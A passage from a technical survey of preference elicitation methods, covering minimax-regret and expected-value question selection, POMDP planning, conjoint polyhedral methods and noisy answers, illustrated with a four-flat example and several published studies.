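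"Best results" can mean several things, since the system doesn't know which answer it will get. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, compared three criteria: the regret left by the worse answer, the average regret over the two answers, and the expected regret, in which each answer counts in proportion to its probability. For the flats, with all weights equally likely, the six possible comparisons give these results.

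| Question | Minimax regret after each answer | Worse answer | Average | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C or D? | C: 0; D: 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B or C? | C: 0.333; B: 2 | 2 | 1.167 | 1.444 |
| B or D? | D: 0.5; B: 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.438 |
| A or C? | C: 1; A: 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A or D? | D: 1.5; A: 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A or B? | A: 0; B: 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Each criterion leads to a different question. A system that guards against the worse answer asks "A or D?", one that uses the plain average asks "C or D?", and one that uses expected regret asks "B or D?". The current solution strategy asks "B or C?".

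Only "B or D?" guarantees that one more question will find the best flat. The regret figures don't show this advantage, because "B or C?" leaves no more regret than "B or D?" whichever answer the respondent gives. But "B or C?" can lead to three questions in total instead of two, because if she answers "B", A, B and D could all still be best. The expected-regret criterion selects "B or D?" by a margin of only 0.006, so its success here was partly luck. To detect the advantage reliably, a system has to plan at least two questions ahead, which takes far more computation.

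Wang and Boutilier show that with standard gambles, where the system can place the bound anywhere in the range, it doesn't have to try every position. As the bound moves up, the regret after a "no" never falls and the regret after a "yes" never rises, and both curves are made of straight segments. For the flats, learning that w is below t leaves no regret when t is 0.25 or less, and the regret then rises to 4 as t approaches 1. The bound that best guards against the worse answer is where the two curves cross, at t = 0.5625. For the plain average, the best bound is at a corner of one of the curves, and for expected regret the system minimises a simple quadratic function within each segment.

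One experiment tested the criteria on a simulated bidder who had to choose a low, medium or high bid for each of three goods. This gives 27 possible decisions and eight possible sets of goods won, each set with its own unknown utility between 0 and 1. With the worse-answer criterion, in all 40 runs the system ran out of useful questions after at most five, and the average minimax regret was 0.8. The plain-average criterion reduced minimax regret to 0.18 after 40 questions, which was worse than asking questions at random. The expected-regret criterion did best, reducing minimax regret to below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 after 40.

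The worse-answer criterion fails because one answer to any question fits the witness's utility function. That answer leaves the witness possible, so the current recommendation's max regret doesn't change. Minimax regret falls only if another option's max regret drops below that of the current recommendation. This often happens with a single weight. After the answer "D" to "A or D?", for example, B's max regret is still 4 but D's has fallen to 1.5. When the regret depends on eight separate utilities, an answer about one of them is rarely enough, so every question seems useless and the system stops.

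The plain average fails for a different reason. The question it scores highest may place the bound at the end of the range, where one answer would be extremely informative but cannot occur. The respondent gives the other answer, the feasible utility set stays the same, and the system picks the same question again. Weighting each answer by its probability fixes this, because an impossible answer has zero weight. The myopic strategy in the later car and house study also used a plain average, but it always placed bounds at midpoints, where both answers are possible.

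The system needs a probability distribution to calculate expected regret, but it uses the distribution only to choose questions. It still chooses the recommendation by minimax regret, which doesn't need one. If the distribution is wrong, the respondent may have to answer more questions, but the limit on her loss still holds. Wang and Boutilier tested this on flight choices, using simulated travellers whose utilities clustered around particular values. When the system's distribution roughly matched this clustering, it recommended the best flight within four questions in every run. When it wrongly treated all utilities as equally likely, regret still fell quickly.

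### Finding a good option and proving that it is good

In the bidding experiments, the recommendations were much better than the system could guarantee. The bidder's actual loss from following the recommendation was below 0.1 after five questions, while the minimax regret took up to 20 questions to fall that far. The flats example shows why. If the system recommended flat B without asking anything, a respondent with w = 0.6 would get her favourite. But the system can't distinguish her from someone who cares only about nearness, so it needs two or three questions to rule out a loss that she wouldn't have suffered.

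Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, found a similar difference in sequential decisions. A Markov decision process is a model in which someone moves between states by taking actions, each with a reward that depends on the state. The system has to find a good policy, a rule for which action to take in each state, without knowing the rewards. It asks questions of the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?"

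An adapted version of the current-solution strategy takes the gap for each action's reward in each state and multiplies it by how often the recommended policy or the witness policy takes that action in that state. So a reward with a gap of 4 that the policy collects at every step takes priority over one with a gap of 10 that it collects one step in ten. In 20 random problems, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards, the system found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions on average. It needed more questions to prove that the policy was near-optimal, and reached zero minimax regret in fewer than 100.

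After 50 questions, a system would therefore often have a very good policy but could guarantee only a much worse result. Whether the remaining questions are worth asking depends on whether the respondent needs the guarantee or only the policy.

The system also reached zero regret without learning much about most of the rewards. At the end, the ranges of possible rewards added up to 67.8% of their original total. Halving the largest gap reduced the total to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly. With the current solution strategy, the system asked nothing about most state-action pairs and up to eight questions about a few that mattered a lot.

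In a larger test, the system had to divide computing resources between two servers as demand changed. The servers would answer the questions, running long simulations for each answer. The problem has 900 state-action pairs, although the rewards are built from a smaller number of server utilities. With the current-solution strategy, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the pairs. When the system instead chose policies and questions to maximise the worst possible total reward, its questions covered 68% of the pairs and regret fell more slowly.

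Both tests used simulated answers, all of them correct. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that people may confuse the immediate reward of an action with the value of where it leads. For example, someone asked about the reward for starting a degree may think of the job that follows. Comparing whole policies would avoid this confusion, but it is harder for the respondent.

### Questions fixed in advance

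Sometimes the system can't adapt its questions, because the questionnaire is on paper or everyone has to answer the same questions. It then has to choose a set of questions that work well together, whatever the answers are. For the flats, the best fixed pair of comparisons is "B or C?" and "A or B?", which leaves a minimax regret of at most 1/3. Two adaptive questions can reduce it to zero, while a fixed questionnaire needs three.

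*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) treats the choice of questions as a robust optimisation problem, which looks for the decision with the best worst case. For a questionnaire of K comparisons, the program minimises the largest regret over all possible sequences of answers, assuming the system makes the best recommendation after each sequence. There are 2^K sequences, or 1,024 for ten questions. To avoid including them all, the program uses constraint generation over sequences of answers instead of rival options. The computation took about 26 minutes on average, which is acceptable when a designer runs it once before printing the questionnaire.

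Planning a whole sequence of adaptive questions was too hard, so the program picks each question as if it were the last, minimizing the worst-case regret that would remain after the less helpful answer. The same criterion stalled in the bidding experiments but worked much better here, probably because a comparison of two complete options constrains many weights at once, while a gamble on one outcome constrains a single utility.

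Vayanos and colleagues report the regret that remains, normalised and averaged over random data sets and different numbers of questions. Lower figures are better.

| How the system chooses questions | Fixed in advance | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Robust optimisation | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| At random | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Ellipsoidal method | – | 0.58 |
| Robust method of Bertsimas and O'Hair | – | 0.72 |
| Polyhedral method | – | 0.82 |
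| Probabilistic polyhedral method | – | 0.83 |

Comparing the two columns doesn't show how much adapting the questions helps, because the fixed figures are the worst over all possible answers, while the adaptive figures are the worst over 50 simulated respondents. The problem is clear from the random questions, whose figures differ between the columns even though they don't depend on earlier answers. In the fixed column, optimised questions give about 23% less regret than random ones. Vayanos and colleagues describe this as a factor of two, which their figures don't support. The reduction is larger in the adaptive column, where optimised questions give about half the regret of random ones.

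They also applied the method to policies for allocating housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. They generated 25 candidate policies and described each by 17 attributes, such as how many people would still be housed after a year, how outcomes differed by race, and how simple the rules were. One optimised question left less worst-case regret than ten random questions typically did. With seven adaptive questions, the system reliably recommended the best policy when answers were consistent, and one ranked sixth or better when they weren't. The policies came from real records, but the respondents were simulated, and officials may find it hard to compare two policies on 17 attributes.

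Vayanos and colleagues also developed a version of the method that maximises worst-case utility instead of minimising regret. They prove that in this version, if the system can randomise freely among its options, no question improves the worst case. For example, recommending B with probability 3/4 and D with probability 1/4 gives every respondent an expected utility of 6.75. For someone with w = 0.375, even her favourite flat has a utility of only 6.75, so no question can raise the minimum. Questions can reduce regret, however, because it measures only what the respondent loses through the system's ignorance.

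### Polyhedral methods from marketing

The polyhedral methods in the table come from *conjoint analysis*, a survey technique market researchers use to find out how much buyers value each attribute of a product. A typical survey asks about ten questions, in each of which the respondent chooses between two or more products. Most surveys use fixed questions, chosen to make the estimated weights as precise as possible.

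In the early 2000s, Toubia, Hauser and Simester developed an adaptive alternative. The weights consistent with the answers form a polyhedron, a solid with flat sides, and each new answer cuts part of it off. The system chooses the question expected to shrink the polyhedron the most, then uses a point near its centre as the estimate of the weights. Boutilier and colleagues observe that halving the largest gap is a special case in which the polyhedron is a box. Polyhedral methods have the same weakness, because they reduce uncertainty wherever it is greatest, even where this makes no difference to the recommendation.

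In the tests by Vayanos and colleagues, the polyhedral method left slightly more worst-case regret than random questions did. But the method was not designed to lower worst-case regret. A market researcher wants to know the weights themselves to predict demand for products that nobody has designed yet, and for that purpose no part of the polyhedron is clearly irrelevant.

Later versions changed how the method handles uncertainty. In 2007, Toubia and colleagues replaced the single polyhedron with a mixture of polyhedra to allow for mistaken answers. Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) limited the number of answers that could be wrong and recommended the option with the highest worst-case utility. The ellipsoidal method of Sauré and Vielma (2019) uses Bayesian updating, so some weights are more probable than others, but it keeps much of the geometry.

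The ellipsoidal method was the strongest competitor in the table, and it did better than robust optimisation on average rank. In the experiments on worst-case utility, its recommendation after ten questions ranked 4.00 on average in the respondent's true order, compared with 4.32 for robust optimisation. In the worst case, however, its recommendation ranked about 19th, compared with about 14th for robust optimisation. A designer who cares about the typical respondent might reasonably prefer the ellipsoidal method, but would prefer robust optimisation if they needed a guarantee.

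### When the options are too many to list

The current solution strategy and robust optimisation both search the available options for each question, which is impractical in problems such as the tour of 300 cities. RIGA, an algorithm by Benabbou and colleagues, computes regret only within a pool of good options and also keeps the number of questions small in such problems.

RIGA is a genetic algorithm, so it improves a population of candidates by combining and randomly changing them. Its candidates are the sets of weights from which the solver produces the pool of tours, whereas most genetic algorithms for this kind of problem use the options themselves, such as tours. In each round, the system uses regret to choose which tours from the pool to ask the respondent to compare, and rules out weights that contradict her answers. It then combines and changes the remaining sets of weights to produce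 new ones, which the solver uses to produce new tours.

The respondent compares only complete tours, so she never has to judge part of a route without knowing the rest. This matters when criteria interact, as in the Choquet integral, because a good partial route may not belong to a good complete one.

The system asks questions only to separate the tours in its current pool, so the number of questions depends on the pool size and the number of rounds, not on the number of possible tours. Benabbou and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows at most polynomially if the designer limits the pool and the rounds accordingly. An earlier exact method, which generates tours from the corner points of the set of feasible weights, can guarantee that the final tour is optimal or nearly so, but may need exponentially many questions.

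On problems with 300 cities and seven objectives, RIGA asked at most 25 questions. An earlier interactive genetic algorithm, IPMA, needed between 30 and 60 on smaller problems with 150 cities and six objectives. The comparison is rough because the problems differed, but it suggests that the number of questions need not increase with the number of options. A patient respondent could answer about 25 questions, although she would have to compare tours on seven objectives each time.

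## Choosing questions by their expected value

Regret-based strategies guard against the largest possible loss, however unlikely. A system that has a probability distribution over utility functions can instead ask the question that improves its final choice most on average. This usually takes fewer questions, but it no longer guarantees a limit on any one respondent's loss.

### From prior to posterior

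The distribution before the first question is the *prior*, P(u). To update it, the system needs a *response model*, Pr(r | q, u), the probability that a respondent with utility function u gives answer r to question q. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(u | r) = Pr(r | q, u) · P(u) / Pr(r).

Pr(r) is the overall probability of the answer, and dividing by it makes the posterior add up to 1. The posterior after one question is the prior for the next.

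Suppose that, before the question, all weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely for the four flats, and the respondent chooses B when asked "B or C?". If she never makes mistakes, the posterior is uniform between 1/3 and 1. If she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, weights below 1/3 remain possible, but each is only a ninth as likely as a weight above 1/3. The examples below assume correct answers.

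The system recommends the option with the highest average utility. A flat's utility is linear in w, so its average utility is its utility at the average weight. At the prior mean of 0.5, the utilities are 5 for A, 7 for B, 5 for C and 6 for D, so the system recommends B.

This averaging assumes that a unit of utility means the same under every utility function, as Boutilier acknowledges. Minimax regret needs a similar assumption.

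### The formula and the four flats

The expected value of information of a question q is

EVOI(q) = Σ Pr(r) · max_x E[u(x) | r] − max_x E[u(x)], summed over all answers r.

The first part is the average utility of the system's recommendation after it receives the answer, and the second is the average utility of the recommendation it would make now.

When asked "B or C?", the respondent says C with probability 1/3. Her average weight is then 1/6, and the system recommends C, worth 8.333. She says B with probability 2/3. Her average weight is then 2/3, and the system recommends B, worth 7.333. The expected value with the question is 1/3 · 8.333 + 2/3 · 7.333 = 7.667. Without the question it is 7, so the EVOI is 0.667.

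| Question | Recommendation after each answer | EVOI | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or C? | "B": B; "C": C | 0.667 | 0.918 |
| B or D? | "B": B; "D": C | 0.656 | 0.954 |
| C or D? | "C": C; "D": B | 0.625 | 0.811 |
| A or D? | "A": A; "D": D | 0.531 | 0.989 |
| A or C? | "A": A or B; "C": C or D | 0.5 | 1 |
| A or B? | "A": A; "B": B or D | 0.25 | 0.811 |

If the system knew w exactly, it could always recommend the best flat, and the average utility would be 7.9375. Perfect knowledge would therefore raise average utility by 0.9375, and a single question achieves 71% of that gain. A question's EVOI is never negative, because the system can ignore the answer. It is zero if the same option would be the best recommendation whatever the respondent said.

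The system can recommend a flat that wasn't in the question. If a respondent prefers D to B, their weight is below 0.375. Over that range, C is better than D on average (8.125 against 7.875), so the system recommends C.

A standard gamble lets the system cut the range of w at any point, but this doesn't help with the flats, because the best cut is at 1/3 and the question "B or C?" already cuts there. Chajewska and colleagues prove more generally that the best cut is always at a tie between two options, each of which is best somewhere in the range. With n such options, the system has to check at most 2n − 1 cuts instead of infinitely many. To see why the best cut is at a tie, suppose the system cuts at 0.4 and plans to recommend C below the cut and B above it. Respondents whose w is between 1/3 and 0.4 would get C although B is better for them. Moving the cut to 1/3, where the two flats tie,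 gives them B and changes nothing for anyone else.

### Information and decision value

A common alternative is to ask the question with the highest *information gain*, the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior. For a yes-or-no question with reliable answers, this is −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. It reaches its maximum of one bit when both answers are equally likely.

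By this measure the best question about the flats is "A or C?", which halves the range of w. Its EVOI is only 0.5, less than that of four other questions. It puts respondents with weights between 1/3 and 1/2 in the same group as those who care mostly about nearness, and the system recommends C (or D, which is equally good on average) to the whole group. If it recommends C, a respondent with a weight just below 1/2 loses almost 2 compared with B. "B or C?" puts respondents with weights between 1/3 and 1/2 in the other group, and their average loss accounts for the whole difference of 0.167 between the two questions.

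"C or D?" and "A or B?" each provide 0.811 bits of information, but the first has two and a half times the EVOI. Each has one answer that would change the recommendation from B, and that answer has a probability of 1/4. Switching from B to C when the respondent answers C to the first question gains 2.5 on average, while switching from B to A when she answers A to the second gains only 1. Entropy does not reflect the fact that B is a poor flat for someone who cares only about nearness but a fairly good one for someone who cares only about quiet.

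Information gain suits systems meant to learn the preferences themselves. In *Active Embedding Search via Noisy Paired Comparisons*, Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019) estimate a respondent's ideal point in a space of items, which can then be used to recommend items, design personal products or group similar people. They would prefer to choose each question by the estimation error it leaves, but that requires new samples from the posterior for every pair and every possible answer, while information gain needs only one batch of samples per round. However, information gain targets low entropy, which is necessary for a low error but doesn't guarantee it.

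They also show how slowly any method must learn when there are many dimensions. If the ideal point could initially be anywhere in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, then after i yes-or-no answers the mean squared error is at least

d · 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe).

This limit falls to a quarter of its value with every d answers. In ten dimensions, halving the typical error that the limit allows takes at least ten more answers. Much of this effort is wasted if the system only has to choose among a few items. For this reason, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) prefer EVOI in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, although they accept that information gain is often easier to compute.

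### The prenatal testing study

Chajewska and colleagues tested choosing questions by EVOI on the decision about prenatal tests. They used utility functions that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women who were considering a test. They divided the functions into five groups and tested the system on each group in turn, with a prior built from the other four. The answers to the system's questions came from the recorded utility functions.

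The system asks standard-gamble questions, each time choosing the outcome and probability with the highest EVOI. The traditional interview instead stays with one outcome until it has found the indifference point. After each answer, the system estimates the expected loss from stopping by drawing utility functions at random from the posterior, finding the best strategy for each, and averaging how much worse the current recommendation would be. It stops when this average falls below a threshold.

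| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold (0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Most questions for any woman | 16 | 16 |
| Average actual loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest actual loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The ranges cover different maternal ages, which change the risks in the model. The full model has 108 outcomes, including some that are impossible or very rare. The averages are far below the roughly 490 questions a full traditional interview would take, partly because the system starts with a prior that reflects which attitudes are common.

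However, individual patients can still lose much more than the average. Under the looser threshold, one woman lost 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stricter threshold reduced the largest loss to 0.087 but required about four or five more questions on average. The published standard deviations can't show how rare the large losses were, because they are too big to be consistent with the published minimum and maximum values.

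The predicted loss was usually higher than the actual loss, so the system tended to ask too many questions. Chajewska and colleagues say the initial predictions were high because the prior was broad.

The questions also seemed easy to answer. People answer most reliably when they are far from indifference, and the probability in the first question was on average 0.41 away from the point at which the woman would have been indifferent. Over 20 questions the average distance was 0.21. But the women never answered these questions, so the study didn't test whether real answers would have been more reliable. It also assumed that each woman's utilities for different outcomes were independent, because 51 records were too few to estimate correlations. Two outcomes that both involve Down's syndrome probably have related utilities, and a system that modeled this relationship could use one answer to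 estimate both.

### When no single question is worth asking

EVOI as defined above is myopic, because it ignores any later questions. This can make a useful first question look worthless.

Suppose a safe option is always worth 0.6, and a risky option is worth 1 if the respondent likes both of its features and 0 otherwise. She likes each feature with probability 0.5, independently. The risky option is worth 0.25 on average, so the system recommends the safe one.

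The risky option is worth 0 if she dislikes the first feature and 0.5 if she likes it, which is still less than 0.6. The recommendation is the same either way, so asking about the first feature has an EVOI of 0. The same is true of the second feature, so a myopic system asks nothing.

If the system asks both questions, it has a 0.25 probability of learning that the risky option is worth 1, in which case it recommends that option. Otherwise it recommends the safe option, which is worth 0.6. The expected value of its recommendation is 0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.6 = 0.7, so the two questions together are worth 0.1.

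Boutilier gives a larger example with seven outcomes. The respondent likes two neighbouring outcomes from a circle of six, and all six pairs are equally likely. An outcome she likes is worth about 0.95 and one she doesn't like is worth about 0.05. The system can choose a gamble on any pair, which gives either outcome with equal chances, or it can choose the seventh outcome for certain, which is worth about 0.75. If it learns that she likes the first outcome, two pairs remain, and the best gamble is worth (0.95 + 0.5)/2 = 0.725 on average. This is just below 0.75, so no single question has any value. But at most three correct answers identify her pair and raise the utility to 0.95. Each question lowers the utility by 0.02 in his example, so three questions lower it by 0.06, well below the gain of 0.2.

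In the flats example, myopic selection does little harm. If the system asks "B or C?" first and then the best second question, the average remaining loss is 0.007. Starting with "B or D?" would reduce it to zero. Failures like those in the other examples occur only when the current recommendation is ahead of every rival by more than one answer can overcome.

### Elicitation as a sequential decision

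Boutilier avoids the problem by treating the whole exchange as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Its parts correspond closely to the elicitation loop:

- The hidden state is the respondent's utility function, which doesn't change during the exchange.
- The belief state is the system's current distribution P over utility functions.
- An action is either a question, which has a cost c(q), or a final decision d, which ends the process.
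- An observation is an answer, with its probability given by the response model.

The value of a belief state is the best that the system can expect from there on:

V(P) = the larger of max_d EU(d, P) and max_q [−c(q) + γ Σ Pr(r | q, P) · V(P_r)].

Here P_r is the posterior after answer r, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Myopic EVOI would replace V(P_r) with the value of deciding immediately.

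With two features, we can solve this equation by working backwards. Let γ = 1, and let each question subtract c from the value. If the respondent likes the first feature, asking about the second is worth 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.6 − c = 0.8 − c. If she dislikes the first, the system stops with 0.6. Asking the first question is worth 0.5 · (0.8 − c) + 0.5 · 0.6 − c = 0.7 − 1.5c, which is more than 0.6 when c is below about 0.067. The coefficient of c is 1.5 because the system always asks the first question and asks the second half the time.

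Most real problems are much too large for this calculation. Each utility can take any value between 0 and 1, a standard gamble can use any probability, and there are infinitely many belief states. Boutilier estimates the value of each type of question with a quadratic function of the gamble's probability and the parameters of the belief state. A program fits these functions in advance by generating random belief states and repeatedly applying the equation for V. During the exchange, the system only looks up values and finds the highest, which took a few hundredths of a second.

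The preparation was slow on the computers of 2002. For four outcomes and six decisions, the main stage took about 3.3 hours, and the resulting values had an average error of about 2.5%. For 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, it took about 38 hours to run 240,000 steps at 0.57 seconds each. In the example with seven outcomes, the resulting policy included the questions that a myopic system would skip. But in other tests, the procedure frequently got stuck in loops or produced nonsensical questions. Boutilier describes his results as preliminary.

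He blames these failures on loose approximation, but another step may have contributed. When answers can be wrong, the distribution becomes a mixture. Each answer splits every part in two, with different weights, so ten answers can produce 1,024 parts. Boutilier calculates a question's value under the mixture as the weighted average of its values under the parts. This generally overestimates the value, though he presents it as exact.

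The flats provide a counterexample. Suppose the system can ask "A or B?" and must then recommend a flat. This is worth 7.5 if the prior is uniform over weights below 0.5 and 8 if it is uniform over weights above 0.5, an average of 7.75. Under the whole uniform prior, it is worth only 7.25. The average is too high because it is calculated as if the system knew which half the respondent's weight is in, whereas someone who answers "B" could be in either.

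Some problems have a structure that makes planning easier. In *The Permutable POMDP*, Doshi and Roy (2008) consider systems that must find out which of several tasks a user wants, such as playing a CD or switching on the television. If every mistake is equally bad and every task is equally easy to recognise, the right kind of action depends only on how uncertain the system is. For example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% might call for a question to confirm the likeliest task, whichever task that is. The planner can sort the probabilities from highest to lowest and solve the problem once, rather than once for each order. Ten tasks have more than 3.6 million orders, so this can avoid a great deal of computation.

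This symmetry is only approximate for devices, and it fails badly for the flats. Recommending C to someone whose best flat is A can leave her worse off by 10, while recommending D to someone whose best flat is C leaves her worse off by at most 1, so a planner that treated these mistakes as equally bad would ask the wrong questions.

### Fast selection from large catalogues

Most practical systems choose questions myopically, but even this can be slow. A catalogue of 1,682 films has about 1.4 million pairs, and a catalogue of a million books has almost 500 billion. For each pair, the system has to find the best item to recommend after either answer. In tests by Vendrov and colleagues, searching all the film pairs took more than a day.

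The simplest way to save time is to consider fewer pairs. Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, consider only pairs that include the item with the highest average utility so far. With m items, this reduces the number of pairs from m(m − 1)/2 to m − 1. In the flats example, this method would still find the best question, "B or C?", because B has the highest average utility so far.

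They also simplify the posterior by giving each level of each attribute its own independent normal distribution. After each answer, the system replaces the exact posterior with the closest distribution of this form, as TrueSkill, a rating method for players of online games, also does. The approximation keeps updates fast but discards any connection between weights that an answer revealed.

The table gives the time needed to choose one question when there are 20 items.

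| Selection method | Time per question |
|---|---|
| All pairs, by approximate EVOI | 10.4 seconds |
| Pairs that include the current best item | 1.05 seconds |
| Current best item and the rival with the largest expected advantage | 0.002 seconds |
| Random pair | 0.0001 seconds |

The restricted method performed almost as well as the full search. After the second question, every pair that the full search chose included the current best item. Guo and Sanner also tried the restricted method on 120 computers and 506 houses, where the full search was too slow to run. It was among the best methods on both, even though the simulated respondents' mistakes followed a different model from the one the system assumed.

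Guo and Sanner's claim that their method works in real time is less convincing for the larger catalogue. At the same speed per pair, choosing among 505 pairs of houses would take about 28 seconds, but they set a limit of a few seconds.

Vendrov and colleagues avoid checking pairs one at a time. Their method works with imaginary options that can have any combination of attribute values:

1. Draw a sample of utility functions from the posterior.
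2. Start with two imaginary options.
3. Estimate the EVOI of comparing them, and change their attributes slightly in the direction that increases it. Repeat until it stops rising.
4. Find the real item that the system would recommend after each answer, and ask the respondent to compare those two items.

The last step relies on a result that Viappiani and Boutilier proved in 2010. If answers are reliable, replacing a question's options with those the system would recommend after each answer never lowers the EVOI. In the flats example, the system would recommend C or B after asking "C or D?". Asking "B or C?" instead raises the EVOI from 0.625 to 0.667.

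This replacement can also stop before it finds the best question. After "A or D?", the system would recommend A or D, so the question stays the same, with an EVOI of 0.531. Gradient methods have a similar weakness because they can stop at a local maximum, so Vendrov and colleagues start each search from ten different points.

On a million books, with 100 sampled utility functions, the gradient method took 2.5 seconds per question and a faster variant took 0.85. A greedy method, which builds the question one item at a time, took 0.77. In the hardest case, with 500 sampled functions and five books to choose from in each question, the gradient method and its variant were faster, taking 3.1 and 1.0 seconds compared with 17.6 for the greedy method.

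The gradient method's questions were good, but not always the best. On artificial data with 5,000 items, it reduced the average loss from 10.45 to 1 within five questions, while the other fast methods needed seven. On the film data, it took six questions to reduce the average loss from just under 0.3 to 0.03, while a much simpler method took five. The simpler method draws two utility functions at random from the posterior and asks the respondent to compare the film that each one rates highest.

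In tests with simulated respondents and a set of 200,000 books, the quality of the gradient method's questions depended on where its search started. It did worse than the competing methods when it started from pairs that split the sampled users evenly. Starting from the favourites of randomly drawn users made it competitive in later questions, although its first question still had an EVOI of 0.076, against 0.089 for the other methods.

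The film experiment also shows the limits of myopic selection. Exhaustive search for the highest EVOI reduced the loss more than the gradient method over the first two questions, but both methods needed six questions to reach a loss of 0.03. Vendrov and colleagues think this is probably because of the search's short horizon. If so, a system with a budget of five or six questions may gain little from finding the exact myopic optimum.

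### Constructing questions from scratch

Vendrov and colleagues eventually turn their imaginary options into real items. When imaginary options are acceptable, a system can construct the question directly. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, do this for a respondent with an unknown ideal point. They place the two options at

μ + r·v and μ − r·v,

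where μ is the posterior mean, v is the direction in which the posterior is most spread out, and r sets the distance between the options. Putting the mean halfway between them makes both answers equally likely. Pointing the pair along v makes the answer as informative as possible about where the ideal point lies. The system then only has to search for the best r.

Nadagouda and colleagues assume that the noise in a respondent's judgement of an option grows with the square of the option's distance from her ideal point. Under this model, answers are unreliable if the two options are nearly identical or if both are far from anything she wants. The best options to compare are therefore a moderate distance apart, whereas a standard response model would favour options that are very far apart. Their noise assumption is plausible, but they did not test it on people.

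Constructing a question takes much less computation than checking existing pairs. With S samples from the posterior and d dimensions, construction takes a number of steps proportional to S · d², while checking P pairs takes a number proportional to P · S · d. For 500 items in ten dimensions, there are 124,750 pairs, so construction takes roughly 1/12,000 as many steps.

If the respondent can compare only real items, the system has to find a suitable pair. Replacing each imaginary item with the nearest real one can make the question uninformative, because the new pair may differ in an unimportant direction. Nadagouda and colleagues instead shortlist pairs whose midpoint and direction are roughly right, then calculate the information gain of each. They tested this on only one person's recorded preferences between summaries of online posts, shortlisting 20% or 60% of the pairs. The system chose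 questions much faster than when it checked every pair, and its predictions were about as accurate.

On artificial data, constructed questions clearly outperformed an earlier synthesis method at a noise level of 0.1, but only barely at 0.001. The earlier method was designed for a different response model, so the comparison favours the constructed questions.

Nadagouda and colleagues select questions by information gain, which makes more sense for their work than for the flats. In one of their tests, which tuned the controller of a simulated robot, the system can choose any setting, so every improvement in the estimate of the ideal setting leads to a slightly better choice.

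### Where priors come from, and what a wrong one costs

A prior based on data from earlier respondents, as in the prenatal study, usually works better than a uniform prior, though uniform priors are convenient for examples. Commercial recommender systems have far more data, and Vendrov and colleagues took their priors for films and books from models of earlier users' preferences. If respondents fall into distinct groups, a mixture of normal distributions can give each group its own centre.

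A system can also adjust the prior to the person. Chajewska and colleagues mention that clinicians have observed that a woman who knows a child with Down's syndrome is more likely to give a low utility to having one. *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation*, by Bonilla, Guo and Sanner, makes such adjustments systematically. It uses a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. The inputs are features of both the user and the item, so what earlier users liked informs the prior for a new user who resembles them. A later section discusses priors from language models.

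A moderately wrong prior may do little harm once the respondent has answered a question. Suppose the agency's past clients mostly worked in the city centre, and it assumes that the probability of a weight falls steadily from its peak at w = 0 to zero at w = 1. The average weight is then 1/3, and without any questions the system recommends D. If new clients' weights are really uniform, they get 6 on average instead of the 7 that B would give them. But with either prior, the best first question is "B or C?", and the system then recommends whichever flat the respondent chose, so after one answer the wrong prior no longer affects the recommendation.

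A prior that rules out the truth is much more harmful. Suppose the agency assumes that w is never above 0.5, but a respondent has w = 0.9. She chooses B over C and then B over D. Under the system's posterior, B is certainly the best flat, so the expected loss is zero and asking "A or B?" has no value. The system stops and recommends B, which is worth 7.8 to her, although A is worth 9.

Giving even a small probability to weights the agency considers unlikely would help. If 5% of the prior were spread evenly over weights above 0.5, "A or B?" would have an EVOI of 0.087 after the same two answers, and the system would have a reason to ask it.

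In Wang and Boutilier's flight experiment, a wrong prior could only waste questions, because minimax regret determined the recommendation. In the fully Bayesian procedure, the prior also determines the recommendation and the estimated remaining loss, so a badly wrong prior can make the system stop too early and report that almost nothing is left to gain.

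## Handling wrong, inconsistent and unstable answers

A wrong answer, like a wrong prior, can make a system stop too early. People misread questions, press the wrong button and misjudge options, and some of their answers depend on how the system asks. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, ten answers are all correct 0.9^10 = 35% of the time. A system that treats answers as certain will therefore rule out the respondent's true utility function in about two-thirds of ten-question sessions.

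### One wrong answer

Suppose a respondent has w = 0.7, so B is worth 7.4 to her, A 7, D 4.8 and C 3. Using the current solution strategy, the system first asks "B or C?", and she says C by mistake, so it limits w to values below 1/3. It then asks "C or D?", and she correctly says D, which puts w above 0.25. D is the best flat for every weight between 0.25 and 1/3, so the system recommends D and reports a max regret of zero, even though D is worth 2.6 less to her than B.

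Her two answers are consistent with each other, but that is no evidence that they are right. Adam and Destercke point out in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret* that either answer to a current-solution question leaves some utility functions in the feasible set. The witness must be better than the recommended option under at least one feasible utility function, or there would be no regret. The recommended option must also be at least as good as the witness under at least one, or the witness would have the lower max regret. So no answer to such a question can contradict the earlier ones, and wrong answers can lower the calculated regret just as right ones can.

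Asking her "A or C?" would have exposed the mistake, because she would have chosen A, which requires a weight above 0.5. But if a system treats her first answer as correct, this question appears to add no information.

### Response models

A system that keeps a probability distribution can allow for errors through its response model. Three are common:

- *Constant error*: the respondent picks the worse option with probability p, however large the difference between the two.
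- *Logistic*: she picks x over y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−[u(x) − u(y)]/s)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with an adjustable noise level s.
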